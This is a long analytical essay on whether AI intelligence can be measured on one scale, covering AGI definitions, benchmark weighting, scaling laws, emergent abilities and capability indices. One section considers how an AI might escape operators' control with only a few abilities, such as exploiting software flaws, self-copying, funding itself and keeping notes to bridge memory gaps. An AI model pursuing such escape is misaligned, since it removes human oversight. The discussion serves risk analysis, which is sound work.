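| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

The tasks are often simple for people. One is to say what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, and another is to recall a grocery list from an earlier conversation. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but don't supply a fixed exam. Anyone can grade a system by hand, so two graders may reach different totals.

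The ten abilities come from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research into how people's scores on different tests correlate. The choice of ten was partly a judgement about AI. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychologist Kevin McGrew lists 16 broad abilities, and Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory ones.

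GPT-5's results are very uneven, with full marks in mathematics and none for storing new memories. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the total can hide such gaps. A system that scored 90% overall but zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend publishing all ten results along with the total. They also say that weighting the ten results equally is only one reasonable choice.

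In August 2026, the website where Hendrycks and colleagues present the definition still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Some of GPT-5's scores probably don't reflect what newer systems can do. For example, GPT-5 scored 0% on working out an unstated rule from feedback, but scores on ARC-AGI-3, a test that requires a similar skill, have since risen greatly.

### How the weights and the average matter

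Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects that equal weights lower a system's score as much for being slow as for being unable to retain anything new. Reynolds proposes weights based partly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people: 14% for reasoning, 13% each for knowledge and mathematics, 12% each for working memory and for reading and writing, 8% each for vision and hearing, 7% for each kind of long-term memory, and 6% for speed. These weights raise GPT-4's score from 27% to about 30% and GPT-5's from 57% to about 64%.

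These weights don't fix the problem with memory. They give memory storage 7%, less than equal weights do, so a system that can't store anything new loses fewer points. Reynolds also proposes teaching a system something and testing it later without access to the earlier session, which would help more.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) builds a generality score from the same psychological theory, but gives half the total to sensory and motor skill. A system with full marks for thinking and none for sensing or moving would score 50%.

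Neither set of weights puts GPT-4 ahead of GPT-5, but weights can easily reverse the order of two systems with different strengths. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) lists the scores of four 2025 models on 17 benchmarks. GPT-5.1 beats Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 13 of them and has the higher average, 58.2 to 56.5. But on ScreenSpot-Pro, a test of understanding what is on a computer screen, Claude leads 36.2 to 3.5. Someone who wanted a model to operate a computer might well count that test twice, which would give Claude the higher average, 55.4 to 55.2.

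Published rankings change in the same way. The company Artificial Analysis combines several benchmarks into an Intelligence Index. *GPT-5.2 Is Frontier Only For The Frontier* records GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro as tied at the top with 73 points. The company then revised the index, and The Decoder's *New Artificial Analysis benchmark shows OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google locked in a three-way tie* gives the new scores as 50 for GPT-5.2, 49 for Claude Opus 4.5 and 48 for Gemini 3 Pro. The revision moved Claude Opus 4.5 from behind Gemini 3 Pro to ahead of it, though neither model had changed.

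The kind of average also matters. In an ordinary average, strength in one area makes up for weakness in another, and Fourati thinks that often shouldn't happen. One alternative is the geometric mean, which for two scores is the square root of their product. Suppose one system scores 90 and 10 in two areas, and another scores 40 in both. The first has the higher ordinary average (50 versus 40) but the lower geometric mean (30 versus 40).

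Fourati combines a range of averages, some of which penalise weak areas even more than the geometric mean does. This lowers GPT-5's score from 58% (one point above the total in the table) to 24%, and GPT-4's from 27% to 7%. The combined score penalises unevenness, as Fourati intended, but is no less arbitrary. A single zero makes a geometric mean zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16%. If GPT-5 had scored 1% on memory storage instead of zero, that would have been about 39%.

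Fourati supports the lower figure, 24%, by noting that it is closer than 58% to GPT-5's results on an earlier set of ARC-AGI puzzles, which were between about 10% and 18%. But Fourati also lists a score of 94% for GPT-5.1 on a mathematics competition. The results vary so widely that one can find a benchmark to match almost any total.

Other critics dispute what counts as having an ability. Hendrycks and colleagues don't want a system to get credit for "contortions", where it uses a strength to cover a weakness, as when a model rereads a very long conversation because it can't store memories. A forum essay, *a bad definition of agi*, asks why writing out intermediate steps of reasoning, which GPT-5 could do during the tests, isn't also a contortion. It also imagines an AI made of four parts that are clever only together, which might fail a test that disables some of them even if the whole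 system was as intelligent as a person. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* adds that the definition doesn't make clear whether performing when prompted is enough to count as having an ability. That matters for control because an escaped system would probably have to act without a prompt for each step.

### Comparing systems without a scale

The lack of a single scale doesn't make every comparison arbitrary. Suppose three systems have these scores on three tasks:

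| Task | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 60 | 70 | 90 |
| Programming | 50 | 50 | 80 |
| Persuasion | 70 | 90 | 30 |

B scores at least as high as A on every task, so A can't come out ahead under any weights. B's lead is 10 times the weight on planning plus 20 times the weight on persuasion, which is never negative. This holds whether or not ten points of planning are worth as much as ten points of persuasion. The ranking of B and C depends on the weights. With equal weights B leads, 70 to 66.7, but if planning counts for half and the other two tasks for a quarter each, C leads, 72.5 to 70.

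Decision theorists say that one system dominates another when it does at least as well on every task and better on some. GPT-5 dominates GPT-4 on the ten abilities. No choice of weights would rank GPT-4 higher, and the two would tie only if the weights counted nothing but speed and the two kinds of long-term memory. Likewise, in Fourati's list, Gemini 3 Pro beats its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on all 17 benchmarks.

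GPT-5.1 beats Gemini 3 Pro on only one test, a programming test, and by only a tenth of a point. For GPT-5.1 to rank higher overall, that test would have to count more than 2,300 times as much as each of the others. Chilson and Schwitzgebel may be right that some plausible formula will always give a very different number, but in a case like this no plausible set of weights reverses the ranking.

However, dominance is relative to a list of tasks, and longer lists make exceptions more likely. Leike and Hutter's proof rules out dominance across all computable environments. Good's ultraintelligent machine would need to dominate people only at human intellectual activities, but Chilson and Schwitzgebel consider even that unlikely.

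A strict pluralist might object even to comparisons on one task. Oldenburg and colleagues describe the view that a language model and a person who both get the right answer to a sum may not be doing the same thing. This may well be true, but the difference matters little to someone running a server. If a model and a human hacker find the same flaw in it by completely different methods, both can get in.

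### Escaping with only a few abilities

An AI system might escape its operators' control even if it lacks some mental abilities. It might find a flaw in software, copy itself to another computer and pay for its upkeep, yet be unable to tell which flat shape folds into a cube. GPT-5 scored zero on visual reasoning, the part of the test that includes such puzzles.

Hendrycks and colleagues allow for this possibility. They define "Self-Sustaining AI" as AI that can operate indefinitely on its own, acquire resources and defend its existence, and they say that this and other strategically important types of AI could arrive before or after AGI. A system whose total score is well below 100% may therefore still be able to escape. If Schneider is right about savants, operators who wait for a system to become humanlike before taking precautions may wait too long.

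Weaknesses can still prevent an escape. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine, whose weakest parts limit its performance. A system that forgot its plan every evening would struggle with an escape that took three weeks. It could keep notes in a file, but Hendrycks and colleagues would call this a contortion and expect it to work badly for projects that take days or weeks. Their objection is a sensible reason not to say the system has a humanlike memory, but operators should still count the notes among its abilities because they could help it escape.

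Pluralism therefore undermines step 2 in its usual form, the claim that the more intelligent party can get its way, but it doesn't refute the argument about control. A pluralist would say that who gets their way depends on the contest, just as the ant's method of navigation depends on the sand. A system gains little from skill at finding software flaws if it has no access to other software, or from skill at persuasion if nobody reads what it writes. But many of the barriers that operators rely on are software, and some AI systems are already very good with software.

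A pluralist can reply that nobody knows which few abilities would be enough for a system to escape human control. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about this. The answer probably differs between deployments. Oldenburg and colleagues similarly say that it is hard to tell whether a machine will become dangerous if we can't measure it by standards that make sense to us. The pluralist's reply is a good one to the claim that systems will escape once they reach a certain total score. But it doesn't show that today's systems are safe, because an operator who doesn't know which abilities are enough can't be sure that a system lacks them. The operator would have to test combinations of abilities in the setting where the system will run, and could still miss a method that no person would think of.

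## The view that an imprecise concept is good enough

In a July 2023 essay on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander argues that "intelligence" is about as fuzzy as most useful words, and that arguments about an intelligence explosion don't require anything more exact. If a small change in the weights can reverse a ranking, he thinks people should stop ranking closely matched minds but can still rank others.

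### Bundles of correlations

Alexander describes concepts as bundles of useful correlations. "Mike Tyson is stronger than my grandmother" is shorthand for many smaller claims, such as that the boxer could lift heavier weights, beat her at wrestling and grip harder. People don't list these claims separately, because they will probably all be true or all be false. Tyson and the bodybuilder Arnold Schwarzenegger are harder to rank, since Tyson might win a boxing match and Schwarzenegger might lift more. But "strong" would be a worthless word only if such abilities were unrelated, for example if arm strength had nothing to do with grip strength and neither helped anyone win a fight.

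People who are good at one kind of mental task tend to be good at others. Alexander reports a correlation of 0.72 between verbal and mathematical scores on the SAT, an American university admissions test, and 0.76 between the grip strength of people's left and right hands. (A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 means the two scores don't rise and fall together.) He concludes that "intelligence" is useful in the same way as "strength".

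If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.72 means that when you pick two candidates at random, the one who is better at maths will also have the better verbal score about 76% of the time. This falls to about 56% if their maths scores are a fifth of a standard deviation apart, and rises to about 99% if they are three standard deviations apart, roughly the gap between an average candidate and the top one in 700. So an imprecise concept can be very reliable for large differences and nearly useless for small ones.

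Psychologists summarise the correlations among many mental tests with the general factor, g, which need not correspond to any single thing in the brain. If each test drew on a random 50 of 100 small, unrelated skills, any two tests would share about 25 skills and their scores would correlate at about 0.5, even though nobody had a general ability that affected every test. Alexander's argument works whatever causes the correlations, and he suggests several possible causes, including schooling, childhood nutrition, exposure to lead and differences between brains.

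### Isolated demands for rigour

Alexander thinks critics who ask for a more exact definition often apply a strict standard only to claims they dislike, which he calls an isolated demand for rigour. In *Beware Isolated Demands For Rigor* (Slate Star Codex, 2014), he imagines the Greek philosopher Heraclitus as a cattle rustler. Heraclitus tells the ranchers that everything changes, so the cow he took is no longer the cow they owned, but he still expects the bank to return his own money.

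Alexander's more realistic example is the crime rate, which combines arson, theft and damage to property. These may rise and fall for different reasons, yet people discuss the crime rate without first proving that a single factor lies behind it. Alexander does not object to the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubting the statistics behind IQ, because Shalizi is just as strict about everything else.

This is a fair reply to a company that advertises its latest model as its most intelligent and then calls the word meaningless when asked about the danger. But it can be reasonable to demand more rigour when more depends on the answer. A crime rate may be good enough for comparing two cities, but a mayor who wanted to evacuate one of them because crime was about to rise sharply would need better evidence. Critics can also demand better evidence from someone who predicts a catastrophe, as long as they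 are equally strict about other drastic predictions.

To explain an intelligence explosion, Alexander imagines a box of steroids with a lid so tight that only a strong person can open it. Anyone strong enough to get the steroids can become stronger still. Similarly, people were once clever enough to invent writing, which made later generations more capable. An AI that was better than people at designing chips could help build a more powerful AI. Alexander says this shows only that an explosion is a coherent idea, not that it will happen.

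The difference matters because the improvements might run out. If each improvement makes possible another half as large, gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on will never add up to more than 20. If each makes possible another twice as large, the total soon becomes enormous. The concept of intelligence doesn't determine which will happen. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten had worked in drug development, where new drugs became harder to find even though techniques improved, and suspected that AI would follow the same pattern.

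### A label for what chimpanzees lack

In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares defend the word by comparing humans with chimpanzees. They note that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry over the last thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. Yudkowsky and Soares use "intelligence" to mean whatever it is about human brains that makes the difference, even though nobody fully understands it. They apply the word to what a mind can do, regardless of what goes on inside it. They say an AI that did world-class research thousands of times faster than people would have an enormous effect whether or not anyone called it intelligent.

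They also say that people caught in a forest fire burn whether or not they understand the chemistry. In If Anyone Builds It's *Is "general intelligence" a meaningful concept?*, they acknowledge that there is no mature theory of generality and that they can't quantify the range of challenges a mind can handle. They suggest asking how much a mind can learn, rather than how much it knows. For example, someone new to a town might memorise the way to the shops and the office, while a neighbour studies a map. The neighbour may be slower on those two journeys but will cope much better with a new one.

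Yudkowsky (2017), in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion*, gives a more exact example of generality. Chollet had argued that general intelligence can't exist, because no method beats chance when averaged over every possible problem. Yudkowsky replies that the real world contains patterns, and some methods can learn more of them than others. Suppose you have to predict a coin that may be biased. A program that always gives heads a 73% chance is ideal for one particular coin. Laplace's rule, named after the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, instead learns from the tosses:

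chance of heads = (heads so far + 1) ÷ (tosses so far + 2)

After four heads in a row, Laplace's rule gives a 5/6 probability of heads on the next flip. For a coin with a 73% bias, the rule soon does almost as well as a fixed guess of 73%, and it can also learn any other bias. A person can do this too, and can also notice that a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, which the rule can't detect. The three can therefore be roughly ordered from least to most general as the fixed guess, Laplace's rule and the person, even though nobody has quantified the gaps between them.

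### Thermometers before a theory of heat

The history of temperature gives this view some support. *Measurement and Measurement Theory* recounts that Galileo measured temperature in 1592 by observing how air in a tube contracted and drew up water, without knowing that heat is the motion of molecules. Daniel Fahrenheit didn't know this either when he invented the mercury thermometer about a century later.

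They couldn't have settled everything in advance, either. To check that mercury expands evenly as it warms, you have to know the true temperature at each stage, which requires a thermometer that you already trust. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, describes this problem and shows how three thermometers disagreed even though they all read 0 at the freezing point of water and 100 at the boiling point:

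| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

At these points, the three thermometers agree about which of two baths is hotter, but not about how much hotter. If a bath warms by 25 degrees a minute on the mercury thermometer, the water thermometer shows rises of 5, 21, 31 and 43 degrees in successive minutes. The same warming looks steady on the first and accelerating on the second. A forecast of explosive growth in intelligence therefore needs evenly spaced units as well as a ranking.

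Henri Victor Regnault made progress in 1847 without first settling what heat was. He required only that thermometers of the same type agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test because the glass affected the reading. When an air thermometer showed 350 degrees, a mercury thermometer made with one kind of crystal showed 360.5 and one made with ordinary glass showed 354. Air thermometers filled to different densities agreed to within about 0.3 of a degree. By this standard, ARC-AGI-3 looks more like a mercury thermometer, because GPT-6 Astra's score depended heavily on the harness.

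A scale can also fail beyond the range where people have tested it. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured furnace heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. According to NYU, critics thought his figure for red heat was too high and saw no reason to think clay shrinks evenly as it gets hotter. But the alternatives were no better established at first, and their main strength was that they agreed with each other. A scale of intelligence that works for toddlers and physicists might fail in the same way for a machine far more intelligent than either.

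### Caloric and the risk of a confident label

Scientists have also given confident names to things that don't exist. Around 1800, many of them believed that heat was caused by caloric, an invisible substance. Caloric even helped Laplace to reach a correct result. In 1821 he assumed that particles of caloric repel each other, and worked out how the pressure P and temperature T of a gas should depend on its density ρ and the caloric in each molecule, c:

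P = K₁ρ²c²

T = K₂ρc²

Here K₁ and K₂ are constants. Dividing the first equation by the second gives P/T = (K₁/K₂)ρ, so pressure is proportional to density times temperature. Real gases approximately obey this law. Because c has cancelled out, the law can be true even though there is no caloric.

Yudkowsky and Soares could reply that "intelligence" names something they can see, the difference between what humans and chimpanzees can do. Used this way, the word resembles "hot", which was useful long before anyone could explain heat. It becomes more like "caloric" if people assume that a single ingredient produces all these abilities and that more of it will produce greater ones. Alexander's phrase for OpenAI's strategy, the "giant blob of intelligence", encourages that assumption, although he uses it to mean a large neural network with a lot of training data.

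Even real correlations between abilities in people might not hold among machines, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel warn about IQ scores. Differences in schooling and nutrition may help explain the correlations in people, but they don't apply to software. A pocket calculator excels at arithmetic but can't read. Alexander notes that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3 on both halves of the SAT. That is some evidence that abilities rise together within one family of models, but two school subjects are a small part of what a system would need to escape control.

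### Brains, culture and numbers

The comparison with chimpanzees is also the usual support for step 2 of the argument, that a more intelligent party can get its way. A forum post, *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals*, objects that this is a sample of one. Chimpanzees are presumably cleverer than the leopards they live alongside, yet leopards kill them. The post's author knows of no general pattern in which the cleverest animal in an area takes charge.

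Grace doubts that individual intelligence explains human power. She imagines a Stone Age genius who struggles all day to get a pot of water, and an average American today who can order drinks from across the ocean. The American benefits from what millions of other people discovered, and from trade and communications that help people work together. Inquirer's *Our collective brain* suggests that a group of modern people left to survive in the wild would probably lose to a group of monkeys.

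Culture can also change much faster than brains. Stewart-Williams, in *How Culture Makes Us Smarter*, notes that the high point of chimpanzee culture is using twigs to get termites out of their mounds, just as it was ten thousand years ago. Humans went from stone tools to spacecraft in the same period.

On this view, a machine slightly cleverer than a person would not be far more powerful than humanity. Grace points out that the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with John von Neumann, perhaps the cleverest of them, working on it. A single machine a little better than von Neumann would be unlikely to match the whole project.

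The usual reply is that culture itself depends on brains. National Geographic's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t* describes an experiment by Lewis Dean, who gave a puzzle box to children, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys. The children worked on it together and succeeded, while the chimpanzees and monkeys treated it as a way to get food for themselves and failed. Dean concluded that building up culture requires a set of social abilities that chimpanzees and capuchins lack or have only weakly.

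That supports part of the reply, because it suggests that minds make the difference. But the relevant ability may be learning from others rather than solving problems alone. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023) that the human capacity for culture was a specialised product of natural selection, not a by-product of intelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares could count this capacity as intelligence, since they use the word for whatever sets human minds apart. But then the word's imprecision matters, because "humans dominate chimpanzees because of their intelligence" becomes true almost by definition and gives no reason to think that a machine with different strengths, such as mathematics, would dominate people.

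Yudkowsky's better reply is that a machine might not need human culture. People built up their knowledge of Go over many generations, while the program AlphaGo Zero learned in three days, by playing against itself, to beat the best human players. Go is an unusually favourable case, because a computer can play millions of games and gets each result immediately. A machine trying to develop a new drug might have to wait months for the results of a trial. Still, AlphaGo Zero shows that a large stock of shared knowledge doesn't always protect people from a machine that starts without it.

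Machines don't have to start without it either, because companies train language models on an enormous amount of human writing. A program can also make copies of itself much faster than people can train new experts. Grace herself guesses that AI systems will be better than people at absorbing information and working together, though she adds that their power may depend on whether people give them money, legal rights and positions of trust. In a discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo argues that humans advanced so quickly partly because of a sudden change in culture that AI training won't repeat. So the comparison with chimpanzees is poor evidence of how fast machines might overtake people, even if they eventually do.

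### Being harmed and knowing how

The forest fire example shows that people can be harmed by something they can't define, but not that they can predict how the harm will happen. Someone in the middle of a fire doesn't need chemistry to know they should run. A fire chief deciding which village to evacuate, however, has to know about the wind, the slope of the land and how dry the trees are. People learned how these affect fires by studying many fires, but nobody has studied a machine far more capable than humanity.

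Yudkowsky and Soares make the specific prediction that such machines could cover the Earth with their own infrastructure and produce enough waste heat to boil the oceans. They base it on further claims about what goals the machines would have and what they could build. Those claims need their own evidence, because the fact that something can be dangerous without being defined doesn't support them.

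MIRI made a similar argument from self-driving cars in 2013. Engineers made progress for decades without agreeing on what counted as a self-driving car. A car of the 1980s could steer around obstacles but wasn't ready for public roads, and in 1995 another drove itself for 98.2% of a trip across the United States. Waiting for a definition would have been silly. However, the engineers did have precise measures close to what they wanted to achieve, such as accident rates and how long a car could run without help. MIRI admits that although AI researchers also have many precise measures, it is hard to know how much progress on any of them contributes to general intelligence.

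## Whether AI abilities rise together as systems are scaled up

MIRI admits that nobody knows how much progress on any one test adds to general intelligence. This would matter less if models improved on all the tests together, because a single number could then summarise many abilities, as the word "strong" does for Alexander's boxer, and forecasters could extend its trend. If abilities rise separately, a forecast about one of them is little help in predicting the rest. Researchers have now scored hundreds of AI models on dozens of tests, so they can check whether abilities rise together.

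### The bitter lesson and scaling laws

The computer scientist Richard Sutton made the best-known case for scale in a short essay, *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He saw the same pattern across seventy years of AI research, in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built their own understanding of the subject into a program, which helped for a while, but then a more general method that used far more computing power overtook it. The methods that kept improving with computing power were search (trying many possibilities) and learning from data.

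Sutton's lesson is about methods, though, and one method can produce many narrow systems. A Go program and a speech recogniser may both learn from data, but neither can do the other's task. Abilities can rise together in one system only if it trains on a task that draws on many of them. Predicting text might be such a task, because a program that predicts the next word well in recipes, proofs and court judgments has to learn something about cooking, mathematics and law.

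Developers train language models mainly by having them predict text, at least in the first and largest stage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the prediction error falls in a very regular way as models grow. If a model has N parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and plenty of data, its error L is roughly:

L = (8.8 × 10^13 ÷ N)^0.076

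Each doubling of N lowers the error by about 5%. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, added the amount of training text, D, which they counted in tokens (words or pieces of words):

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

The 1.69 is the error that would remain however large the model and its training data became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Their own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 1.69 + 0.08 + 0.16, or about 1.94. A model with ten times the parameters and ten times the text would need about a hundred times the computing power and would reach about 1.81. (Other researchers later refitted the data and got different constants, but kept the form of the equation.)

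The error is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. An error of 1.94 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14%, and 1.81 to about 16%. A hundredfold increase in computing power raises this probability by about two percentage points. The formula doesn't show which predictions improved, so the model may have become better at spelling surnames or at chemistry.

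Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a long sum, and the probability a model assigns to the right answer rises from 1% to 99%. Its error on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but its average error falls by only 0.00005, so a model could learn arithmetic without anyone noticing from the scaling curve. The same is true of any ability that matters in only a tiny fraction of text, such as finding a certain kind of flaw in a server's software.

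According to Oldenburg and colleagues, realists about intelligence take these smooth curves as a sign that one process underlies all intelligent behaviour. But a smooth average can also come from many separate skills that systems acquire at different times, just as a city's population grows smoothly even though each birth is a sudden event.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collected cases of skills that seemed to appear suddenly as models grew. Versions of the language model GPT-3 with fewer than 13 billion parameters got almost no three-digit sums right, but scores jumped at 13 billion. The paper called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' scores.

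Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mostly from how answers were marked. A sum counted as right only if every digit was right, which can make steady progress look sudden, as in the earlier example of a test with ten steps. When they gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, the same models improved gradually. They also found that over 92% of the claimed jumps in BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks, occurred under two marking rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

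That explains many of the jumps but perhaps not all. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) reports tasks on which models did no better than guessing until their prediction error fell below a certain level, even with marking that gave partial credit. Schaeffer and other colleagues (2024) described another difficulty, with multiple-choice tests. Whether a model picks the right answer depends on how much probability it gives to each of the wrong ones, and the right answer's probability can rise smoothly while a wrong answer's rises too.

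Researchers have therefore explained much of the suddenness, but they can't forecast every ability. Scoring without partial credit is also sometimes appropriate. An intruder who completes nine of the ten steps needed to get into a server is still outside, and operators care about the tenth step. They might predict it by measuring progress on the other nine, but they would have to know in advance which ability to measure. If abilities rise together, operators would not need to know this, because they could treat progress on other tests as a warning.

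### Comparing many models at once

To find out whether abilities rise together, researchers borrow methods from IQ research, where they produce the general factor, g. They give many models the same tests and look for the weighted sum of scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between models. This sum is the first principal component. If there are K tests and every pair has the same correlation r, the first component's share of the variation is:

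share = (1 + (K − 1) × r) ÷ K

With five unrelated tests, the share is 20%. It is 60% if every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, and 100% if all five agree perfectly. Factor analysis, a related method, excludes variation unique to each test, so its percentages are not strictly comparable with these.

An early study of this kind, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. The researchers concluded that three factors explained the scores better than one, and labelled them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (raw prediction of text). Together the three explained 82% of the variation. The statistical fit was poor, as the researchers expected with so few models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same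 three groups.

Larger models tended to do better on all three factors, with correlations of 0.70 for comprehension, 0.51 for reasoning and 0.49 for language modelling (predicting raw text). Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (0.44) but worse at language modelling (−0.50), so this training may have improved one ability and harmed another.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, instead found one general factor and a smaller one for knowledge and reading. The published version uses scores downloaded in March 2024 from Hugging Face, a site where anyone can post a model. They started with 3,862 models, removed near-copies and kept 591, with scores on 12 tests of reasoning, mathematics, reading and specialist knowledge. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, gives the general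 factor's share as about 66%. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), model size, measured by the number of parameters, explained only 25% of the differences in the general factor.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed about 100 public models. The first principal component of their scores on standard tests explained about 80% of the variation, and the first three together explained about 97%. Within each family of models, the first component rose linearly with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. The paper also used these components to predict performance on harder tasks, and found that some abilities that had seemed to appear suddenly followed an S-shaped curve that was predictable from weaker models. This is some of the best support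 for the single-scale view, because the components predict scores as well as describe them.

A newer and larger factor analysis than Burnell's also favours one factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on 10 widely used benchmarks, and that every benchmark depended heavily on it. The paper treats this partly as a fault in the benchmarks, since ten tests that measure the same thing provide little more information than one.

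| Study | Models | Tests | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Three factors, 82% together |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | One general factor, about 66%, and a smaller one |
| Ruan and colleagues | About 100 | 8 | First component about 80%, first three about 97% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | One factor, 75% |
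| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | One component, 90%, or 77% without the trend over time |

These results conflict less than they seem to. Burnell's three factors correlate with each other at 0.22 to 0.51, so there could be a weak general factor above them, as there is in the usual theory of human abilities. The choice of tests also matters, since Ilić and Gignac had no tests of raw text prediction, which made up one of Burnell's factors. The *ADELE technical blog* adds that psychologists needed decades to assemble tests that cover human intelligence, and that AI systems may need a different set, just as children need different tests from adults.

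### Taking out the passage of time

Among children aged four to fourteen, the taller ones know more words because height and vocabulary both increase with age. Among eight-year-olds alone, the connection is much weaker. Comparing AI models from different years raises the same problem, because a model from 2025 will beat one from 2019 at almost anything, even if the developers improved each ability separately.

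Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings that two benchmarks give to AI models. The median is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same subject and still 0.68 for benchmarks in different subjects, such as mathematics and coding. But Epoch AI warns that some benchmarks include models released six years apart, which pushes the correlations up.

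Krakauer tried to remove the effect of shared progress over time. He used 19 models with complete results on five tests, covering general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first component explained 90% of the variation. He then fitted a straight line to each test's improvement over time and looked only at whether a model was better or worse than its release date would suggest. The share of variation explained fell to 77%, which corresponds to an average correlation of 0.71. Models that were ahead of their time in one subject were usually ahead in the others, so shared progress explains only part of the pattern.

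Krakauer also argues that the general factor has begun to weaken as companies specialise. Its share was 92% among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, and 77% among models from the following six months. Each figure comes from only seven models, so one or two unusual releases could account for the drop. A later figure of 64%, on four tests, comes from four models, and he agrees that it can't establish a second factor.

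His evidence for trade-offs is weaker than it looks. When he removed the general component, seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He infers that models gain in one area at the expense of another. But the five tests have almost equal weights in the general component, so removing it leaves roughly how far each model is above or below its own average on each test. No model can be above its own average on every test, so with five tests, these leftovers will have an average correlation of about −1/4 even if no trade-off exists.

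In the leftover variation, scores in competition mathematics and advanced science were still correlated (0.59), as were scores in school arithmetic and programming (0.53). This suggests some narrower groups of abilities under the general one, though 19 models are too few to be sure.

All these methods are also limited to describing differences within a particular collection of models. If every model in it could reason equally well, reasoning would not show up as a factor. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) avoid this in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*. They wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as how much specialist knowledge or attention it needs, and had a language model rate thousands of questions on them. A system's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. This gives a profile of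 abilities rather than one number, and adding a new model doesn't change the others' profiles. The profiles also helped predict whether a model would succeed on questions it had not yet tried. People still choose the scales, but the profiles at least show on which of them a system is weak.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The most developed attempt to put AI models on one line is the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. Each model has a capability, C, and each benchmark has a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The expected score is:

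score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a × (C − D)))

Here a is the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1. A model with a capability of 135 scores about 18%, and one at 150 scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 50%. A model at 165 scores 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−1.5)), or about 82%, and one at 180 scores about 95%. Going from 165 to 180 adds much less to the score than going from 150 to 165, because a model at 165 already gets most of the questions right.

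This lets researchers compare models that never took the same test. If some models took an easy benchmark and others took a hard one, the few that took both show how much harder the second is. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce all the scores.

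The method assumes that one number can represent a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say this is false, but they wanted to see how useful the assumption would be. The formula fit the data quite well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounted for about 81% of the variation on average. However, it had been fitted to these same scores, which is a weaker test than predicting new ones. Their capability numbers also track METR's time horizons, which measure the length of task a system can complete.

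The current version of the index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places every other model in relation to those two. The leading models have risen as follows:

| Model | Released | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
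| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 |

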